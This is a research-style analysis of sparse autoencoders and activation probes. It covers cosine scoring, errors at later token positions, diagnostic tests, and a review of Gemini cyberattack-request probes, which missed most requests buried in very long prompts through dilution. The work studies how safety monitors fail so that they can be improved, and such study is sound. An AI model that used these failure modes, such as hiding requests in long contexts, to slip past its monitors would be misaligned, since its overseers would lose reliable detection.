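Cosine scoring kept an advantage under every rule. The TopK row is the most informative because, with encoder weights of length 1, the inner product and the cosine rank a token's latents in the same order, apart from the bias. Their accuracies still differ by 16 percentage points, which selection within a token can't directly explain. The activation values differ because, for the same cosine, the inner product is larger on a longer vector, and this adds variation that the probe can't use. However, 80% of latents were inactive in the inner-product version and only 6% in the cosine version, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

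#### Probing results

The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and 65,536 latents, with an average of 80 active per token. All versions explained about 77% of the variance. Over three training seeds, single-latent probing accuracy averaged 66.7% with the inner product, 80.8% with one learned exponent and 81.3% with separate exponents. The table gives the breakdown for one seed.

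| Task | Inner product | One exponent | Separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | 64.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Programming language | 51.5% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Occupation in biographies (average of three sets) | 61.3% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Product category | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 91.5% | 92.4% | 88.0% |
| News topic | 70.5% | 73.6% | 73.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first three rows. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries useful information about sentiment, but only the version with separate exponents did worse than the inner product on the sentiment task.

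They attribute most of the gain to features that the standard SAE never learns. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 live latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary. These unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 57% for unmatched cosine latents. When they restricted both dictionaries to matched latents, the difference in accuracy fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

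The matching rule may exaggerate how different the dictionaries are. Two latents counted as a match only if their directions were similar and their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. Inner-product activations grow with the norm and cosine activations mostly don't, so latents with the same direction could fail the correlation requirement.

Another of their experiments suggests that the standard SAE had already learned much of the missing information, but that the inner-product score seems to obscure it. They changed only the scoring rule of trained SAEs. Switching the standard SAE to the cosine score raised its result from 69.4% to 76.3%, almost equal to the 76.6% of an SAE trained with that score. Switching the cosine-trained SAE to the inner product lowered its result to 69.8%. Changing the score after training isn't a practical fix, because the explained variance fell from 71%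 to 60%.

Naihin and Stambler also tested whether the gain comes from the extra weight that squared error gives to long vectors. They divided each token's loss by its norm or by its squared norm. Dividing by the squared norm penalizes equal relative errors equally, as unit-length targets do. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to only 53.2% and 53.6%, compared with 64.8% for the cosine version, so reweighting the loss produced little of the gain that came from changing the score.

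These accuracies are comparable only within an experiment. In three experiments with the same layer, dictionary size, sparsity and 50 million training tokens, the standard SAE scored 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1%, and the cosine versions scored 64.8%, 76.6% and 81.6%. The cosine versions scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher within each experiment, but the standard SAE's results varied by 20 points across experiments.

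Individual latents were about as easy to understand in the two cosine SAEs as in the standard one. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would activate. By this measure, 20.1% of standard latents were interpretable, compared with 21.3% and 19.2% in the cosine versions. But cosine latents allowed more precise interventions. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 latents most relevant to a concept, the effect on that concept was 21.8 times the unintended effect on others with cosine latents, and 1.4 times with standard latents.

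#### Limits of cosine scoring

The gain was smaller in other models, at 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and an average of 5.3 in Qwen3-1.7B. It didn't hold in the deep layers of the LayerNorm models. The study doesn't cover instruction-tuned models or models above 8 billion parameters. Its attempts to train comparable JumpReLU SAEs failed because thousands of latents stayed active per token.

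The standard SAE explained 77% of the variance over all tokens, but on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, its reconstructions were 9.5 times too long and its fraction of variance explained was $-184$. These results are hard to accept as reported. If both variance figures came from the same dataset, the variance of the longest quarter could be at most 0.5% of the variance over all tokens, which is implausible for the longest vectors. The figures may come from different samples or ways of averaging. An independently trained SAE also had a large negative value, so the problem with long vectors may be real, but its size is uncertain.

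Cosine SAEs aren't fully robust to changes in norm either. When Naihin and Stambler multiplied the norms by random factors between 0.5 and 2 during training, explained variance fell by 4.5% to 5.8% for cosine SAEs and by 1.8% to 3.4% for standard ones. The cosine encoder passes on little information about the norm, but the decoder still has to reproduce it.

Another version avoids this conflict by restoring the norm after decoding:

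$$\hat x=\lVert x_c\rVert\,\frac{W_d f}{\lVert W_d f\rVert}+b_d$$

In one run, it explained 76.7% of the variance, reached 78.3% accuracy and left 4.3% of latents inactive. This version looks safer than one with a learned exponent if norms may change after training, but no one has tested it under such a change.

The probing results also lack an important comparison with an ordinary SAE trained on unit-length inputs and targets, as in the OpenAI paper. Training this way would prevent the norm from affecting the scores, and it wouldn't need a new scoring rule. The results favour removing most of the norm's influence on the latents, but without this comparison they don't show that cosine scoring is the best way to do it.

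### Errors at later positions

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. Its SAEs take unit-length inputs, so a larger raw norm at late positions can't be the direct cause. With this scaling, the raw norm doesn't affect the encoder's scores, and the same relative error adds the same amount to the loss at every position.

A positional offset could still have an indirect effect by changing the vectors' directions. But a growing offset with a fixed direction should make reconstruction easier, because one latent can represent it while the rest of the vector shrinks. The SAEs did learn such latents in GPT-2 Small, so positional information survived normalization. Of the two most frequently active latents, one grew stronger later in the text and the other was stronger earlier, apart from the first token.

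The paper's hypothesis that later positions contain more features fits better. The second token's vector can depend on only two tokens, while the sixtieth can depend on sixty. If TopK keeps 32 latents and a vector consists of 40 orthogonal features of equal size, the squared error is 20% of the squared length. With 64 such features, it is 50%. The hypothesis is untested, and the experiments used texts of only 64 tokens.

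Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern over 1,024 tokens in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The residual-stream SAE's error rose quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly until it levelled off. Since they used one scale for the dataset, a rising norm could have contributed. It is less likely to be the full explanation, because the error for attention outputs also rose for about 100 tokens before staying nearly flat. Averaging over more tokens tends to reduce the norm of these outputs, which would lower the squared error if the relative error stayed the same. The error for MLP outputs peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

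A low reconstruction error can be misleading, as it was for the first token in GPT-2 Small. In the layers where that token has a very large norm, its normalized error was lower than at other positions, but replacing its vector with the reconstruction harmed the model's prediction at that position more than elsewhere. The OpenAI paper suggests that the large component helps later tokens' attention, contributes little to the first token's own prediction, and may be subtracted again in the final layer.

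Dilution can explain why the error stays small. Suppose the first token's vector has a large component of norm 3,000 and an orthogonal part of norm 300 that matters for predicting the next token. An SAE could omit the smaller part entirely and have an error of only about 1%, because that part contains about 1% of the squared length. But once the final layer removed the large component, the information needed for the prediction would be gone.

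## Testing whether a failure at late positions comes from the norm

A change in norm is only one of several reasons a probe or SAE that works early in a text may fail later. The direction that represents the concept may have rotated, or a positional offset may have shifted every score. Late vectors may contain more features, and late text may have different content. If a monitor takes the highest score in a text, a longer text gives it more tokens to choose from. Normalizing the probe's input corrects only for a change in norm, so it's worth finding the cause first.

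### A sequence of tests

The tests need recorded activations and labelled examples from early and late positions, with the same mix of labels and subjects at both.

In this invented example, a probe for complaints takes its weights and threshold from passages near position 100, where the median norm is 60. Complaints there score 9 on average and other passages 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the threshold is 6. Near position 5,000, the median norm is 120. Complaints score 22 and other passages 18, so the probe classifies every passage as a complaint. The error rates assume equal numbers of complaints and other passages.

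| Activations | Complaints | Other passages | Errors at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Late | 22 | 18 | 50% |
| Late, rescaled to norm 60 | 11 | 9 | 50% |
| Late, rescaled, with the early mean replacing the late mean | 7 | 5 | 16% |
| The same, with refitted weights | 9 | 3 | 0.1% |

A first test is to plot score against norm for late tokens that have the same label. A score is the norm times a cosine, so if the norm drives the scores, the points lie near a line through the origin. A flat cloud means that the norm varies through components the probe ignores. In the example, a late passage that isn't a complaint would score about 15 at norm 100 and 21 at norm 140. This increase fits the norm explanation, but the scores themselves are too high, because an early passage of the same kind stretched to norm 100 would score only 5. The plot is a rough screen because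 longer vectors may also differ in content, and the slope is hard to see where norms vary by only 8%, as they do at the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The next test scales every late vector to the early median norm without changing its direction. If the scores return to 9 and 3, scale alone explains the failure. In the example they fall to 11 and 9, both still above the threshold. The reverse test stretches the early vectors to norm 120 to see whether the failure appears. Here the scores become 18 and 6, so the probe would accept about half of the other passages, whereas it accepts nearly all of the late ones.

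Subtracting the average of the rescaled late vectors and adding the average of the early ones tests for a positional offset. The average score is 10 at late positions and 6 at early ones, so this lowers every late score by 4. A return to 9 and 3 would point to an offset. In the example, the scores are on the correct sides of the threshold again, but the gap between the groups is 2 instead of 6. The groups now overlap, so no threshold can separate them completely.

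Rescaling has to come before this step, because doubling every vector also doubles the average vector. If the norm had doubled and nothing else had changed, the raw late scores would be 18 and 6. Replacing their average of 12 with the early average of 6 would give 12 and 0, which would look like the successful removal of an offset even though there was none. The mix of labels also matters. If 80% of the late passages were complaints, the late average would contain part of the concept, and the subtraction would lower every score by another 0.6.

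The next step is to refit the probe on some of the late texts and test it on the others. If the new probe works as well as the old one did early on, the information is still there but in a different direction. If it fails, a linear probe can no longer find the property at that position. In the example the refit succeeds. Suppose the average complaint and the average other passage differ by a vector of length 6 at both positions, and each probe points along that difference. Late in the text, the gap along the old probe's direction is only 2, so the direction must have turned by $\arccos(2/6)$, or about 70 degrees. Refitting would also have absorbed a change in scale or an offset, so a successful refit is weak evidence of a change in direction unless the earlier steps have ruled those out.

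The last comparison uses the model's own normalized read. Leaving out the gain and the constant $\sqrt d$, the early scores become $9/60 = 0.15$ and $3/60 = 0.05$, with a threshold of 0.10. The late scores become 0.18 and 0.15, both above the threshold, so the early probe also fails on the normalized read. It would have worked if only the scale had changed. With the refitted probe, the gap is 0.10, the same as at early positions, so the next block still receives the difference between complaints and other passages at full strength, and the fault lies with the early probe. If the refitted probe's gap had shrunk to 0.05, dilution would have weakened the property for the model too.

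A monitor that takes a maximum over tokens also needs a control that samples the same number of tokens from every text before taking the maximum. If false positives then return to their level at early positions, the number of tokens caused the increase.

The same sequence of tests works for an SAE if the score is replaced by the reconstruction error divided by the vector's squared length. Recording the number of active latents also helps. If allowing a TopK SAE more latents brings its error at late positions down to the early level, late vectors may contain more features, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggested. One should also check how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues measured this by position in Gemma 2 9B and found signs of slightly less harm at the first few tokens, but the measurements were too noisy to confirm this.

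### Changes in content and direction

Late text usually differs from early text in more than position, and changes in what the text says can break a probe more thoroughly than a change in norm could. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They replayed conversations to the model, including one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and asked questions at different points. For each set of questions $Q$ they computed a margin,

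$$\sum_{q\in Q}\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the answers correctly on the whole.

The margin stayed roughly the same throughout the conversation for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Doubling the norm of every vector would double the margin, and adding the same offset to every vector would leave it unchanged, so neither could reverse its sign. The general questions also came after the same conversations, so a positional effect common to all tokens should have affected them too. When Lampinen and colleagues staged an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the representation swung back and forth, even though position only increases.

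Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. A probe refitted late in the conversation might then track what a speaker in that role would assert instead of what is true, and we couldn't tell the difference from its high accuracy on the new labels.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives an example of a direction that changes with context. It compares a probe fitted on isolated words with one fitted on words in Wikipedia sentences. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the isolated-word probe had an AUC of 91% on words in sentences, close to its 94% on isolated words. As the representation of each word's last token incorporated more context, the two probes' directions diverged, and the isolated-word probe performed much worse than the sentence probe. Putting a word into a sentence changes both its position and its surroundings, so the experiment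 doesn't separate their effects.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found the same pattern when the dataset changed. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural-network probe scored 0.63 on the kind of data it had trained on, but 0.35 after training on other tasks. On long answers, the scores were 0.32 and 0.12. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset worked well, so the information was still present. They caution that answer length, subject and difficulty change with the task.

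A fragile design can also score well on familiar data. On such data, reading only the last token of the answer scored 0.57 and averaging over all its tokens scored 0.58, where each score is the mean for a Llama and a Gemma model. On data from a different task, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25, respectively.

### SAEs trained on 128 tokens of GPT-2

In 2024, Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with about 25,000 latents, described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom trained them on sequences of 128 tokens, although GPT-2 accepts 1,024. Anders (2024) ran them on web text at the full 1,024 tokens in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*.

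The SAEs behaved normally up to position 128. Beyond it, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose steeply, and replacing activations with their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions much more. The SAEs at layers 1 to 4 deteriorated most. Anders judged that the last layer's SAE still worked up to about 200 tokens, while the one at layer 0 was reliable only up to the training length.

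In two reading tests, the harm from reconstructing a layer depended on the length of the text. On short passages from Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word, reconstructing an early layer did little harm and reconstructing a late one did more. On the Children's Book Test, which gives the model 20 sentences of context, reconstructing an early layer did more harm than reconstructing a late one. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on that test was 41.9% without reconstruction, about 0% with some of the early layers reconstructed, and about two thirds of the original with later layers reconstructed.

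Apart from the first token, Anders found very slightly smaller norms at later positions, so a rising norm can't explain this failure. Shorter vectors with the same directions would tend to activate fewer latents, but the SAEs activated far more. Scale may still have contributed in layers 2 to 5 on the Children's Book Test, where a cluster of prompts had very large norms and reconstructing their activations sharply reduced the probability of the correct answer.

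#### Latents for position

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from the SAE at layer 0. Its input is the residual stream before the first block, where each vector is exactly a token embedding $t$ plus a learned position vector $p_i$. Researchers could therefore calculate how each latent responds to every combination of token and position.

About 50 of the latents respond mainly to position. The first few positions each have their own latents, and the remaining position latents each cover a range of neighbouring positions. Beyond position 128, these latents activate as though the token were much earlier in the text. Latents for particular tokens also fail late in the text. One that normally detects arrows such as "->" also activated on the word fragment "leep".

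The formula for a latent's score suggests why. Before the ReLU, latent $k$ has the score

$$w_k\cdot t+w_k\cdot p_i+b_k$$

where $w_k$ contains its encoder weights and $b_k$ includes all the constants. Training could adjust the weights to the first 128 position vectors but never saw $p_{300}$. Suppose the arrow latent scores $-1.5$ on "leep" at the trained positions. If $w_k\cdot p_{300}$ happens to be 2 higher than the values it met in training, the score rises to 0.5 and the latent activates on the wrong token. The SAE also has no latent that can reproduce $p_{300}$ itself.

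This is a failure of the kind that an offset causes, so rescaling wouldn't repair it. Replacing the mean should. At layer 0, the average vector at position 300 is $\bar t+p_{300}$, where $\bar t$ is the average token embedding. Replacing it with the average at position 100 gives

$$t+p_{300}-(\bar t+p_{300})+(\bar t+p_{100})=t+p_{100}$$

which is exactly the kind of vector the SAE trained on.

When a reader suggested a similar test, Anders agreed that position vectors probably explained most of the failure at layer 0 but doubted that they explained it in later layers. Activations there are at least ten times larger, so the original position vector makes up only a small part of them. Positional information could still contribute to the failure in later layers, because the blocks can add more of it to the stream. But the direct evidence for positional latents comes from layer 0, and the worst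 deterioration was in layers 1 to 4.

An SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70M didn't break down in this way beyond 128 tokens, although it too had trained on sequences of at most that length. Pythia uses RoPE, so a longer text adds no new position vectors. This result supports the explanation based on position vectors, but it covers only one layer of a very small model, and the Pythia SAE also differed from the GPT-2 SAEs in having trained on sequences of varying length.

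### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues found a much larger failure in a current system, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read a middle layer of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the long tests, they embedded requests in code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates for some of the probes, with thresholds chosen on short prompts.

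| Probe | Missed attacks: short | Missed attacks: long | False positives: short | False positives: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
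| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to dilution, because a harmful request is a tiny part of a long prompt. If a request has 100 tokens that score 5 each and every other token scores $-1$, the average score is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens and $-0.999$ in one of 900,000.

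Attention probes have the same weakness. If each token of the request has a weighting score 5 higher than the rest, it gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then receives 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.6% in the long one. Kramár and colleagues' attention probes missed 88% of attacks on long prompts and produced no false positives there, which contradicts their statement that attention probes suffer from false positives on long prompts.

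#### What helped

Taking a maximum prevents this dilution. MultiMax does this most directly, by giving the probe several heads and summing each head's highest token score. With 20 heads, it missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging within windows of 10 tokens before taking the maximum worked much better, because a single unusual token then has less influence.

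AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, found a probe with similar results. The probe was trained on short prompts, but the search also used some long ones to choose between designs, so its success doesn't come only from generalizing from short text.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem. It reduced the overall weighted error to 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the window probe, but training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

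#### Whether the norm played a part

Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether the norm caused the failure. The AlphaEvolve probe applies LayerNorm to its input, but it also changes the pooling, adds gates and uses different regularization, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The window probe missed slightly fewer long attacks, and its description includes no normalization step.

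The two linear probes in the table are more informative. Both learn their weights by averaging over short prompts. At test time, one still averages, while the other takes the highest value of a moving average along the text. This change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. Weights learned on short prompts could therefore still detect nearly all the requests in long ones, which they couldn't have done if the activations had changed beyond recognition.

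The placement of the requests supports the same conclusion. Some came before the code, some after it and some just before the last repository. If Gemini's tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in most chatbots, the text after a request at the start can't change the norm or direction of that request's activations. The main results combine the three placements, but if the three were equally common, the attention probe must have missed at least 64% of the requests at the start, even if it missed every request in the other two placements.

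It caught only 12.1% of all long attacks. Even if all the attacks it caught were at the start, it would have caught only 36% of the long attacks there. By the same calculation, the probe that averages over tokens missed at least 97% of the long attacks at the start. Most of these misses must come from the pooling.

The false positives are harder to explain. The highest moving average flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 13.6% of long ones. The increase could come from taking a maximum over more tokens, from larger norms late in the text, or from unusual code in the repositories. Taking the maximum over the same number of tokens from short and long prompts would remove the first cause. Repeating the test with late vectors rescaled to the early median norm would then show how much of the remaining increase comes from the norm.
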